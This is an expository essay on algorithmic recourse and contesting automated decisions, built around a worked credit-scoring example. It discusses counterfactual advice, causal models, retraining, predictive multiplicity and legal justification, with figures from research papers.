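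Some people have no recourse, even when the model is simple and public. A pensioner with a fixed income of €24,000 and no missed payments scores 44 with the bank's formula. He can follow every step of the sum, but he has no job to stay in and cannot raise his pension. The rule list for Florida defendants is just as clear, but a 19-year-old man can only wait until he is older.

Design choices that barely affect accuracy can decide who is left without recourse. Ustun and colleagues trained several models on data from 30,000 credit card customers, varying how strongly the training favored using few inputs. The error rate hardly changed, but the models with fewer inputs left some people without recourse. For those who still had it, the typical change needed rose from 20 to 39 percentiles, meaning they had to move at least that far up or down the ranking of customers on some input. The people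 without recourse lacked it because of an input that recorded whether someone had *ever* defaulted. A lender could replace it with one for recent defaults.

In another experiment, they left borrowers under 35 out of the training data. The typical young adult rejected by that model had to move 66 percentiles on some input to be approved, compared with 14 for a model trained on everyone. The effort needed to reverse a rejection also differed between men and women in German credit data, although the model didn't use gender. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) proposes training credit models to equalize this effort between groups, so that lenders don't discover such gaps only afterwards.

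### Why causes matter

The bank's letter told our applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of €42,000. Suppose she takes a new job that pays exactly that. Her years in the job fall from three to zero, so she scores 20 + 42 − 8 + 0 = 54, and the bank refuses her again. In a new job, she would need €48,000.

The letter also mentioned eight years in the job, which is five more than she has. If she stays and her pay rises by €1,500 a year, she will earn €36,500 after three years and score 60.5. So the letter understated what she needed to change if she planned to move and overstated it if she planned to stay. Both statements were true only if nothing else changed. Wachter and colleagues had warned that a change of career could undermine advice in this way.

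*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) therefore searches for the action that takes the least effort, rather than the nearest set of facts that would have led to approval. In its example, an applicant has a salary of $75,000 and $25,000 in the bank, and the lender approves people whose salary plus five times their balance is at least $225,000. If only one number changes, the applicant needs a $25,000 raise, to $100,000, or a balance of $30,000. But if people in this situation save 30% of their salary, a $10,000 raise, to $85,000, would be enough, because it would also increase the balance to $28,000.

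The general method uses a causal model, a set of equations F for how each fact depends on other facts and on a person's background. It has three steps:

1. Work backwards from the person's facts to the background that the equations don't explain, written F⁻¹(x). In the example, this is the $2,500 of the balance that doesn't come from saving 30% of the salary.
2. Replace the equation for whatever the person changes with its new value. This gives the altered equations F(A), where A is the action.
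3. Recalculate every fact that depends on the change, and check whether the decision h comes out differently.

In symbols, the software minimises cost(A; x) subject to h(F(A)(F⁻¹(x))) ≠ h(x).

The equations are hard to get. Wachter and colleagues left causes out because they thought it extremely hard to build an accurate causal model and explain it to lay people. They are probably right about a whole credit file, but a bank can avoid the worst mistakes without a full model. For our applicant, it would only need the rule that a new job resets the years in the current job to zero.

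Even a perfect causal model can't guarantee that a recommended change will work, because a second attempt never happens under identical conditions. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) gives the example of a student who is advised to attend office hours and retake an exam two weeks later. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) points out that her state of mind on the day can also affect the result. Honest advice would therefore often have to be given as a probability.

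Changes also take time. *Follow the Herd* (October 2026) tries to learn realistic routes from historical data on how people's circumstances changed. It uses a diffusion model, the kind of AI behind many image generators, to propose a series of steps instead of a single change. Nobody has to write the equations by hand, but this applicant may not be able to follow a route that was common in the past.

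### What the advice takes for granted

Barocas and colleagues identify four assumptions behind explanations that pick out a few inputs:

- **A change in an input corresponds to a clear action.** "Increase your income" could mean a raise, longer hours or a new job, and these have different effects on the score.
- **The data can put different inputs on a common scale.** The two lenders with opposite advice show how arbitrary this can be.
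- **The decision has nothing to do with the rest of a person's life.** Someone who wants a new job for its health insurance would pay a high price for staying put to get a loan.
- **The model is stable, monotonic and has only two outcomes.** Monotonic means that moving further in the recommended direction never hurts.

A model that isn't monotonic might favour people with two to four years in their job over people with five or more. An applicant who was advised to stay in her job longer would then become ineligible again if she stayed for five years. Most lenders also decide what interest rate to charge. If the bank tells her how to qualify for a loan at 15%, she doesn't learn how to get one at 7%, and she may not realise that a cheaper loan was possible. The bank may even prefer to steer her towards the rate that earns it the most.

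*From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) argues that advice should at least be realistic for the particular person, which a general list of changeable inputs can't ensure. But a bank would have to know about an applicant's health, family and plans to work out what is realistic for her. Barocas and colleagues see a paradox, because the bank would have to invade her privacy to respect her autonomy. Offering several options and letting her rule some out would be less intrusive, though she may not think of every constraint in advance.

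### How advice expires

Banks regularly retrain their models on new data, so the applicant may do everything the bank recommended and then face a different formula. Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, measured how often this would make advice fail. They trained a model on one set of records, generated advice for the people it rejected, trained the same type of model on a second set and checked whether the advice still worked. These are the failure rates for Wachter and colleagues' method:

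| Type of model | Bail records, 1978 to 1980 | School pupils, Jordan to Kuwait | German credit, after corrections to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98% | 66% | 4% |
| Random forest | 1% | 76% | 37% |
| Boosted trees | 0.5% | 57% | 24% |
| Small neural network | 91% | 50% | No advice found |
| Larger neural network | 0.1% | 30% | 0% |

There is no obvious pattern, and a model's accuracy didn't show whether its advice would work, since all five models of the bail data were at least 94% accurate. Causal advice could fail too, and 96% of it did for the random forest on the credit data.

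Searching for the smallest change is part of the problem because it tends to put people just over the cut-off, where a slight shift in the model is enough to get them rejected again. Rawal and colleagues showed that, under certain assumptions, advice to make smaller changes is more likely to fail.

The obvious remedy is a safety margin. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, look for the change x″ that minimises

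max over δ of loss(M(δ), x″) + λ × cost(x, x″)

M(δ) is the model after an update δ, and the loss is high if that model would reject x″. The software considers the worst update within a set range and picks a change for the applicant that should still lead to approval after that update. Suppose our bank might reduce the weight on income from 1 to 0.9. An income of €42,000 would then no longer be enough for the applicant, even if she stayed in her job, so robust advice would be to aim for about €47,000.

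This table compares robust advice with advice from Ustun and colleagues' method, for logistic regression. The cost is the total size of the recommended changes, after putting the inputs on a common scale:

| Second data set | Standard advice still worked | Cost | Robust advice still worked | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, after corrections | 53% | 0.85 | 94% | 3.13 |
| Californian business loans, different period | 16% | 1.50 | 98% | 3.14 |
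| Pupils at a different Portuguese school | 43% | 5.29 | 67% | 10.88 |

Robust advice was much more reliable, but it required people to change two to four times as much. An applicant who could have managed €42,000 might give up when told she needs €47,000, even though €42,000 would be enough if the bank never changed its formula.

None of these percentages is a good forecast for a real bank. Rawal and colleagues found that 4% of the advice failed, while Upadhyay and colleagues found 46%, although both used Wachter and colleagues' method, logistic regression and the corrected German data. Both teams worked with stored records and assumed that people would carry out the advice exactly. Upadhyay and colleagues also simulated people's opinions about which changes are hard. These experiments therefore can't show how many rejected applicants would follow the advice, or how many of those would get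 their loan.

### When many people follow the same advice

Advice can fail even if the bank keeps its formula. Suppose the bank has enough money for 100 loans and gives them to the applicants with the highest scores, which puts the cut-off at 60. It tells 40 rejected people how to reach 60, and all of them do. Now 140 people qualify for 100 loans, so the bank has to raise the cut-off.

*Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) proposes choosing both who gets advice and what score they should aim for, so that the advice still works after the cut-off moves. In experiments on synthetic and real data, giving people individual targets could make the advice more reliable, but following it took more effort. A shared target was generally the better compromise when moderate reliability was enough. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon and Radanović, 2025)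 describes software trained to predict how the pool of applicants will respond and to give advice that stays valid for a set period.

These methods make advice more accurate, but they can't increase the number of loans. Withholding advice from some people so that it works for others would be hard to justify to those who get none. A bank could instead tell everyone that the target may change and how much it has changed in the past.

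### Satisfying the model or repaying the loan

Following advice can raise a person's score without making them a better borrower. Ustun and colleagues' software listed being 60 to 89 days late with a payment for the first time as one of the changes a 28-year-old could make, presumably because the model had picked up a quirk in the data. No sensible lender would give this advice, but a lender could easily miss bad advice that was less absurd.

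Freiesleben and colleagues describe successful recourse as changing both the decision and the true outcome, so that the bank approves the loan and the borrower repays it. The easiest way to change the decision, such as switching to an email address that contains your name, may not make repayment more likely. The email rule in the last section was an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people aim at it.

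*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) suggests designing the model and the advice together, so that following the advice leads to real improvement. In its experiments, causal advice substantially reduced the incentive to game the model and made predictions more accurate.

If a bank tells a rejected applicant only about changes that would make her more likely to repay, she might reasonably object that it is hiding easier changes that would also get her the loan. The best reason for hiding them is that she too would suffer if she borrowed money she couldn't repay. That reason doesn't apply if she was already a safe borrower and the model underestimated her. In that case, the easier change would correct a mistake, and limiting the advice to real improvements would make her work for a loan she already deserved.

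### Similar people, opposite advice

People would also expect two nearly identical applicants to get nearly identical advice. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, proved that this isn't always possible.

They consider any method that gives each person x a list of numbers φ(x), one for each input, showing which way to move. SHAP and LIME values can be read like this, and so can the difference between a counterfactual and the person's facts. A method is *recourse sensitive* if, for everyone who has a way to get a good enough result,

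φ(x) = α × (y − x) for some α > 0

where y is a set of facts that the person can reach and that gives such a result. In other words, the numbers must point towards a solution, though they needn't say how far away it is. A method is *robust* if φ is continuous, so that it never jumps between people who are almost the same. The theorem states that, under mild conditions, for any way of measuring what counts as good enough, there is a continuous model for which no method has both properties.

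A lender might offer loans of up to €5,000 and loans from €15,000, but refuse every amount in between. Suppose applicants can change the amount they ask for by at most €6,000. Someone who wants €8,000 can then get a loan only by asking for less, so the advised change must be negative, while someone who wants €12,000 must ask for more, so it must be positive. If the advised change varies gradually between these two amounts, it must be zero somewhere along the way. An applicant at that point would be advised to change nothing, although everyone between €8,000 and €12,000 has at least one way to get a loan.

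The same conflict can arise in decision trees, neural networks and other models flexible enough to have two such directions. Fokkema and colleagues tested LIME, SHAP and two gradient-based methods on a program that rejects profile pictures with too little contrast between the person and the background. For one rejected picture, every method produced a uniform map, and following it wouldn't have changed the contrast.

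They think recourse should come first when the two properties conflict. Counterfactuals put it first, but their recommendations occasionally change abruptly. For example, the lender would tell one applicant to ask for a smaller loan and her neighbour, who wants €100 more, to ask for a larger one. Neither recommendation is wrong, but it is better to list both options, because the set of options can change much more gradually than a single recommendation. The bank's formula avoids the conflict in the simplest case, where people can change any input, because there is always one nearest way to reach the cut-off.

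### Should the bank have to keep its word?

If a bank tells an applicant to stay in her job, she may turn down a better one to follow that advice. Wachter and colleagues suggest that lenders could agree by contract to approve anyone who meets the terms of a counterfactual within a certain period, or could keep using the old model for that person. Barocas and colleagues interpret this as a proposal that the law should treat the advice as a promise.

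There is a good case for it. The bank decides when to retrain its model and knows how often its past advice has failed, while the applicant knows neither. Recourse is also more valuable if people can rely on it. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes philosophical work that treats recourse as a lasting ability to reverse decisions rather than one lucky reversal.

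The harm from keeping a promise to lend depends on how much the estimated risk has risen since the bank made it. Suppose the bank accepts a default risk of up to 10%, and 30 applicants return after doing what it asked, but a retrained model now puts their risk at 12%. Lending to them would lead to 3.6 defaults on average, compared with 3 among 30 borrowers at the 10% limit. If a recession had raised their risk to 30%, there would be nine defaults on average, and many of these borrowers would be worse off with the loan than without it.

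Lenders who have to keep their promises may also respond by asking for more than they need or by giving no advice at all. So it would be sensible to bind them only for a limited time and on stated conditions, with an exception for a serious deterioration in the applicant's finances or the economy. The exception would need to be narrow, or it would swallow the promise. For our applicant, the bank could write:

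> If you apply again before 1 December 2027, we will lend you the same amount at no more than 7% interest, as long as you have missed no further payments and earn at least €42,000 in your present job or €48,000 in a new one.

This is more useful than the counterfactual in the first letter because it covers the job change, specifies the interest rate and gives her a date to work towards. A bank that isn't willing to make such a commitment should at least tell applicants that its advice is based on the current model and may no longer be valid when they reapply.

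## Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

Suppose our applicant thinks the bank should have lent her the money, and she wants to contest the refusal rather than get advice for next time. She needs evidence that the refusal was a mistake. EU law lets people contest fully automated decisions, but it doesn't specify what counts as a good objection.

Freiesleben and colleagues try to fill this gap by holding organisations to their own standards. Most disputes never reach a court, so the applicant will probably have to persuade the bank itself. She has a better chance if she can show that the refusal was a mistake by the bank's own rules. The researchers set aside objections to the rules themselves, for instance that they are too strict or discriminatory.

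### Two ways to be wrong

A decision can be wrong about the person. The bank wants to lend to people who will repay. If y is 1 for someone who would repay and 0 for someone who wouldn't, the right decision about that person is simply

d* = y

Nobody knows y when the bank decides, so the bank has to rely on probabilities and accept some mistakes. A decision can therefore also be wrong on the facts, meaning the kinds of facts that the bank takes into account. The right decision in this sense is

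d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise

x is the applicant's true income, missed payments and years in the job, p(x) is the real share of people with those values who repay, and τ is the lowest share the bank accepts. The bank's actual decision can differ from d(x) because the bank has only a model's estimate of p and its own record of x, and either may be inaccurate.

Suppose the bank requires a 90% chance of repayment, and 88% of people with our applicant's facts would repay. Refusing her is right on those facts. But if 100 such people apply, the bank wrongly turns away about 88 who would have repaid, and none of them can prove it because nobody can yet observe whether they would repay. A student whom a school accuses of cheating can more easily show that the school is wrong, because she either cheated or didn't, and there may be evidence of it.

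### Why a strange explanation proves little

Freiesleben and colleagues use decision trees trained on old German credit data to show that little can be concluded when an explanation clashes with common sense. Many scholars expect such clashes to expose mistakes.

One decision tree refused an applicant who wanted to borrow 1,344 marks, and the counterfactual explanation was that it would have approved a request for 1,382. Common sense suggests that two nearly identical requests should get the same result, and that asking for more shouldn't help. If that is right, the tree is wrong about at least one of the two requests. But perhaps both deserved a refusal, and the mistake would be approving the larger one. Common sense can also be wrong. Any lender with a cut-off treats some nearly identical people differently, and there are good legal reasons to refuse a 17-year-old and accept an 18-year-old.

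For the same applicant, LIME gave the size of the loan a positive weight, as if borrowing more made people more likely to repay. This is even weaker evidence that the decision was wrong. Suppose a model estimates a 40% chance of repayment for a small loan and 45% for a larger one, when the true chances are 45% and 40%. The estimates are wrong, but a bank that requires 90% is right to refuse both loans. Even the conclusion that some estimate is wrong holds only if LIME approximates the model closely enough.

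The anchor came from another tree, which refused everyone with a certain checking account status who wanted a loan for more than 31.5 months. A common-sense rule might be that people with enough savings should get such loans. Ten past applicants met the conditions of both rules, so if the common-sense rule is right, the tree was wrong about them. An applicant without enough savings learns nothing from this about her own refusal, and one with enough savings could appeal to the common-sense rule directly, without the anchor.

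In each case, the clash shows at most that the model makes a mistake somewhere near the person, as nearly every model does. The tree behind the 1,344-mark refusal was right only 68% of the time, compared with 70% for approving everyone, so a serious lender's model would probably produce fewer oddities. But the same logic applies to a better model. It also applies to explanations that pass Günther and colleagues' test of informativeness, because people can learn a lot about a model without learning whether it is right.

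### Three kinds of evidence that can reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal. Any of them could help our applicant:

| Evidence | In the loan example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect features | The missed payment wasn't hers, and the bank left out €2,000 of her income | 20 + 34 − 0 + 6 = 60 |
| Predictive multiplicity | An equally accurate scorecard is 26 + income − 4 × missed payments + 2 × years | 26 + 32 − 4 + 6 = 60 |
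| Overruling evidence | She has signed a contract for a better-paid job | The formula has no input for it |

**Incorrect features** are the most convincing evidence. Once she has proved the true facts, the bank can't defend the refusal without disputing its own formula. But she has to find both mistakes, because correcting only the missed payment gives her 58 and correcting only the income gives her 52. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to see the data that the organisation used about them and to try a limited number of other values in the model, which she can do by hand with the bank's formula.

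**Overruling evidence** is relevant information that the model doesn't consider. A student accused of cheating can show a professor her drafts and notes, but a model that reads only the finished essay can't take them into account. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the principle that people should judge on all the available evidence. They offer a proof that considering more evidence never increases the expected number of decisions that are wrong about the person, if the predictions are as good as the evidence allows.

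The proof works for a cut-off of 50%, but not for every cut-off. Suppose 91 of 100 applicants would repay, and a bank that requires a 90% chance of repayment lends to them all. It makes nine mistakes, all defaults. New evidence then divides the applicants into 50 who would all repay and 50 of whom only 41 would. The bank now refuses the second group and makes 41 mistakes by turning away people who would have repaid. The new evidence still helps the bank by its own standards, because a 90% cut-off implies that one default is as bad as nine wrongly refused loans, but it harms those 41 applicants.

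It is also unclear how much new evidence should count. If the contract is for €50,000 and the bank enters the new job into its formula, she scores 20 + 50 − 8 + 0 = 62. But she hasn't started the job yet, and the bank may have no data on borrowers who were about to change employers. She has to persuade an official that the contract makes her a safe borrower. Applicants will also tend to submit only favourable evidence. Someone who has heard that her employer is about to close is unlikely to mention it, so an official who takes every submission at face value will lend too generously.

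**Predictive multiplicity** means that equally accurate models give different outputs for the same person. The bank's scorecard and its rival can't both be right on the facts about our applicant. If the bank had no good reason to prefer its own, she was refused by chance. More generally, if an organisation picks one of many equally good models at random, then

chance that the model is wrong about her ≥ the smaller of (share of models that approve her, share that refuse her)

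Suppose 30 of 100 models approve a loan applicant and 70 refuse her. If the facts warrant a loan, 70 models are wrong, and if they don't, 30 are. Either way, a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. This minimum cannot exceed 50%, so disagreement among models can show that a refusal was close to a coin toss, but not that it was probably wrong.

### How often do good models disagree?

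How many people's predictions depend on the choice of model varies greatly with how researchers count them. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) used data on defendants scored by COMPAS. A model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave different predictions from the best one for more than 17% of the defendants, and the choice of model affected the predictions for 44%.

In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) trained about 500 decision trees on a simplified version of the COMPAS data and found conflicting predictions for 48% of people. An exhaustive search found more than two million trees and conflicting predictions for 52%. These figures include people about whom only one tree disagreed with all the others, so the group proposes a *conflict ratio* for each person, the share of models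 in the minority. For our applicant in the example with 100 models, it is 0.3. The result also depends on which models count as equally good. An experiment on employment data included trees up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best, and a bank could reasonably object to having its model compared with those.

Disagreement was less common in a study of a tool that prisons use. Catalonia has used RisCanvi since 2009 to assess the risk that prisoners will reoffend. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built 78 simple point systems that could replace it, all about equally accurate, and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. All 78 agreed on nearly 70% of these people, and on average, any two systems agreed on 91% of them. Most of the disagreement was about people close to the cut-off. The researchers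 required the systems to have similar error rates for different groups and never to raise someone's risk score for making progress in prison, which may have reduced disagreement.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) reports that multiplicity can affect marginalised people disproportionately. It is less clear how much multiplicity affects final decisions. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that research on multiplicity generally doesn't test whether differences between models still matter once a person decides.

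### Should disagreement between models count?

A bank has to use some model, and nearly every model has plausible alternatives. If a different result from one of them were enough to overturn a borderline refusal, it would cast just as much doubt on a borderline approval.

Equal accuracy can also be misleading. The rival scorecard in the loan example gives everyone at least six points more than the bank's, so it approves everyone the bank approves and some others. If both scorecards classify the same number of people correctly, exactly half of these extra borrowers would default. A bank that accepts a 10% risk of default therefore has a good reason to keep its own scorecard. Freiesleben and colleagues allow for this, because their argument applies only if the bank has no good reason to consider its model superior. The applicant would have a stronger case if the rival scorecards approved as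 many people as the bank's and led to no more defaults. The bank would also have to select these rivals without looking at her file, as the group recommends, because otherwise anyone could search for a model that happens to favour them.

If scorecards like these were split over her, the bank's formula alone couldn't justify refusing her. The split would be a good reason for someone to look at her payslips and new contract, though it wouldn't show that she should get the loan. Frohnapfel and colleagues likewise recommend that organisations not rely solely on automation when the conflict ratio is high. The amount of computing needed to estimate the ratio seems manageable. In a test on invented data, 200 models trained on random resamples of the data estimated the conflict ratios well, while 10,000 models all trained on the same data missed much of the conflict.

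Singh and Castillo would go further for prisoners and give each person the lowest risk score that any of the models produces. They call this "a built-in appeal" and base it on the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Compared with their basic point system, using the lowest score reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly classed as reoffenders from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%. The current RisCanvi model misses 84% of reoffenders. A person's score also depends on how many models the authorities keep, because adding a model can lower the score but never raise it.

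They propose this for punitive decisions, where the person is harmed if their risk is overestimated. It is less suitable for loans, because the bank would have to lend to anyone who passed at least one of its scorecards, and some of these borrowers would end up with debts they couldn't repay.

### Enough for a review, or enough for a reversal?

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, agree that counterfactuals alone are a poor basis for contesting decisions. But they distinguish information that is enough to trigger a review from information that is enough to overturn a decision, and adopt the lower standard. By that standard, a strange explanation can be useful. The man who could have got a loan by asking for 38 marks more hasn't proved that he deserved one, but the explanation is enough to justify reviewing his file.

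They think counterfactuals work best against discrimination, a topic Freiesleben and colleagues leave aside. "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" may be enough on its own. In their view, a candidate should be able to rely on it even if a smaller change, such as one more year of experience, would also have got him the interview.

It is difficult to find the counterfactual that would show a decision was wrong. A model might still reject a black woman if only her race or only her sex were changed in the input, but accept her if both were changed. With five protected characteristics and one alternative for each, there are 31 combinations to test. An employer who chooses which result to report has little reason to choose an incriminating one.

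Counterfactuals are also an inefficient way to find errors in a record. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its record overstates her debts relative to her income. A counterfactual would reveal the error only if it happened to include that ratio. If the bank showed her the record, she could check it directly. Similarly, telling our applicant that €42,000 would have been enough does not reveal either mistake in her file.

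A counterfactual can still help people work out which evidence to bring. Yaojun, a vegan, learns that a hospital's model puts him at high risk of chronic fatigue and wouldn't if he weren't vegan. The pattern is plausible because vegan diets often contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. His diagnosis could be what Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence, and the counterfactual helps him see that it matters. This works only because he knows about iron. Huang and Grote therefore want people to be able to ask a model several what-if questions, with help from case workers who know the subject and the law.

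Both papers support what-if questions, although answering them can conflict with privacy and trade secrets. The papers differ on how far the organisation will cooperate. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that both sides want the right decision, and leave open who should supply the evidence when that isn't the case. Huang and Grote treat contesting as adversarial from the start. That seems more realistic, especially for multiplicity, where the bank would have to train other models and give the applicant the results to use against it.

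### A justification instead of an explanation

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that a refused loan applicant needs a justification of the decision more than a description of the model. Suppose the software reports that being 55 contributed 40% towards a refusal, or that the applicant would have got the loan at 50. A developer could use this to look for faults, but the applicant still doesn't know why the bank considers age relevant or whether the law allows it.

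Górski wants the bank to state the facts of the case and the legal and contractual rules, and to explain how the result follows from them. The bank should also say which kinds of data it used and why they are relevant. Górski compares this to a court ruling, because a Polish court that relies on an expert witness can't simply write that the expert has decided. Likewise, a bank that relies on a score shouldn't simply cite the score.

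A justification for our applicant might read:

> We lend only to people who are very likely to repay. You have missed a payment, you earn less than our average applicant, and you have been in your job for only three years. In our experience, people in this position default more often.

This explains why a missed payment counts, which the formula doesn't. Suppose, though, that the bank's software also refuses everyone from her postcode before it runs the formula. Every sentence in the letter could still be true, and the reasons could be good enough to justify a refusal. But they would have nothing to do with why the bank refused her, because it would have refused her even with a perfect record.

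Unlike the bank's decision, a judge's ruling depends on its written reasons, even if something else influenced the judge, because an appeal court can overturn it if those reasons are bad. If our applicant refutes the bank's letter, the software will still refuse her. The letter would be more useful if the bank had to reverse the decision whenever its stated reasons turned out to be false. An auditor could also test the letter by removing the missed payment, raising her income and years in the job, and running the system again. If the system still refused her, the letter hadn't given the real reason.

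Górski also says that formulas and weights are no use to consumers. That is probably right for a model with hundreds of inputs, but our applicant needs the formula to learn that correcting both mistakes takes her to exactly 60. Górski suggests that language models could write justifications, but concedes that these might be only "seemingly convincing". This risk is serious, because Veldanda found that language models readily justify opposite decisions on the same facts.

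### Should a decision be automated if people can't challenge it?

Freiesleben and colleagues, Huang and Grote, and Górski do not report how often people challenge automated decisions or how often they succeed. Those figures alone would not show how many decisions were wrong. If a bank refuses 1,000 applicants, 20 object and ten of them win, the bank may have wrongly refused hundreds of others who never objected, or the ten may have been the only clear mistakes. To find out, someone would have to review a random sample of the uncontested refusals.

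Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that training rival models, answering what-if questions and considering new evidence could be costly. But they argue that without such support, the right to contest a decision could become meaningless. If an organisation can't provide that support, they find it "questionable whether the decision should be automated at all".

There is a good case for this view. Automation saves money partly because nobody has to listen to each applicant. If the bank can't afford to listen even to those who object, some of its savings come at the expense of the people it wrongly refuses. The Houston school district, which wouldn't simply correct mistakes in its teachers' scores, is an extreme example.

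A human decision isn't necessarily easier to challenge than an automated one. An official can refuse to reconsider, and nobody can rerun her decision with the correct facts. Huang and Grote note that contesting a decision is more complicated when a person made it with a model's help, because the applicant also needs to know how that person used the output. A bank could comply with a ban on automated decisions by having an officer confirm every refusal without reading the file, which would leave the applicant worse off.

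It therefore makes more sense to set the same condition for human and automated decisions. People must be able to see the facts about them, correct them, and present new evidence to someone who can reverse the decision. An organisation that can't offer this for an automated system shouldn't use the system for high-risk decisions. The bank could meet the condition with little effort, because recalculating a score takes seconds and only evidence like the job contract needs an officer. SyRI would have failed it, because the state didn't tell people that it had flagged them. If reversing a decision later can't undo the harm, as when someone has already spent a month in jail, the hearing has to come before the decision takes effect.
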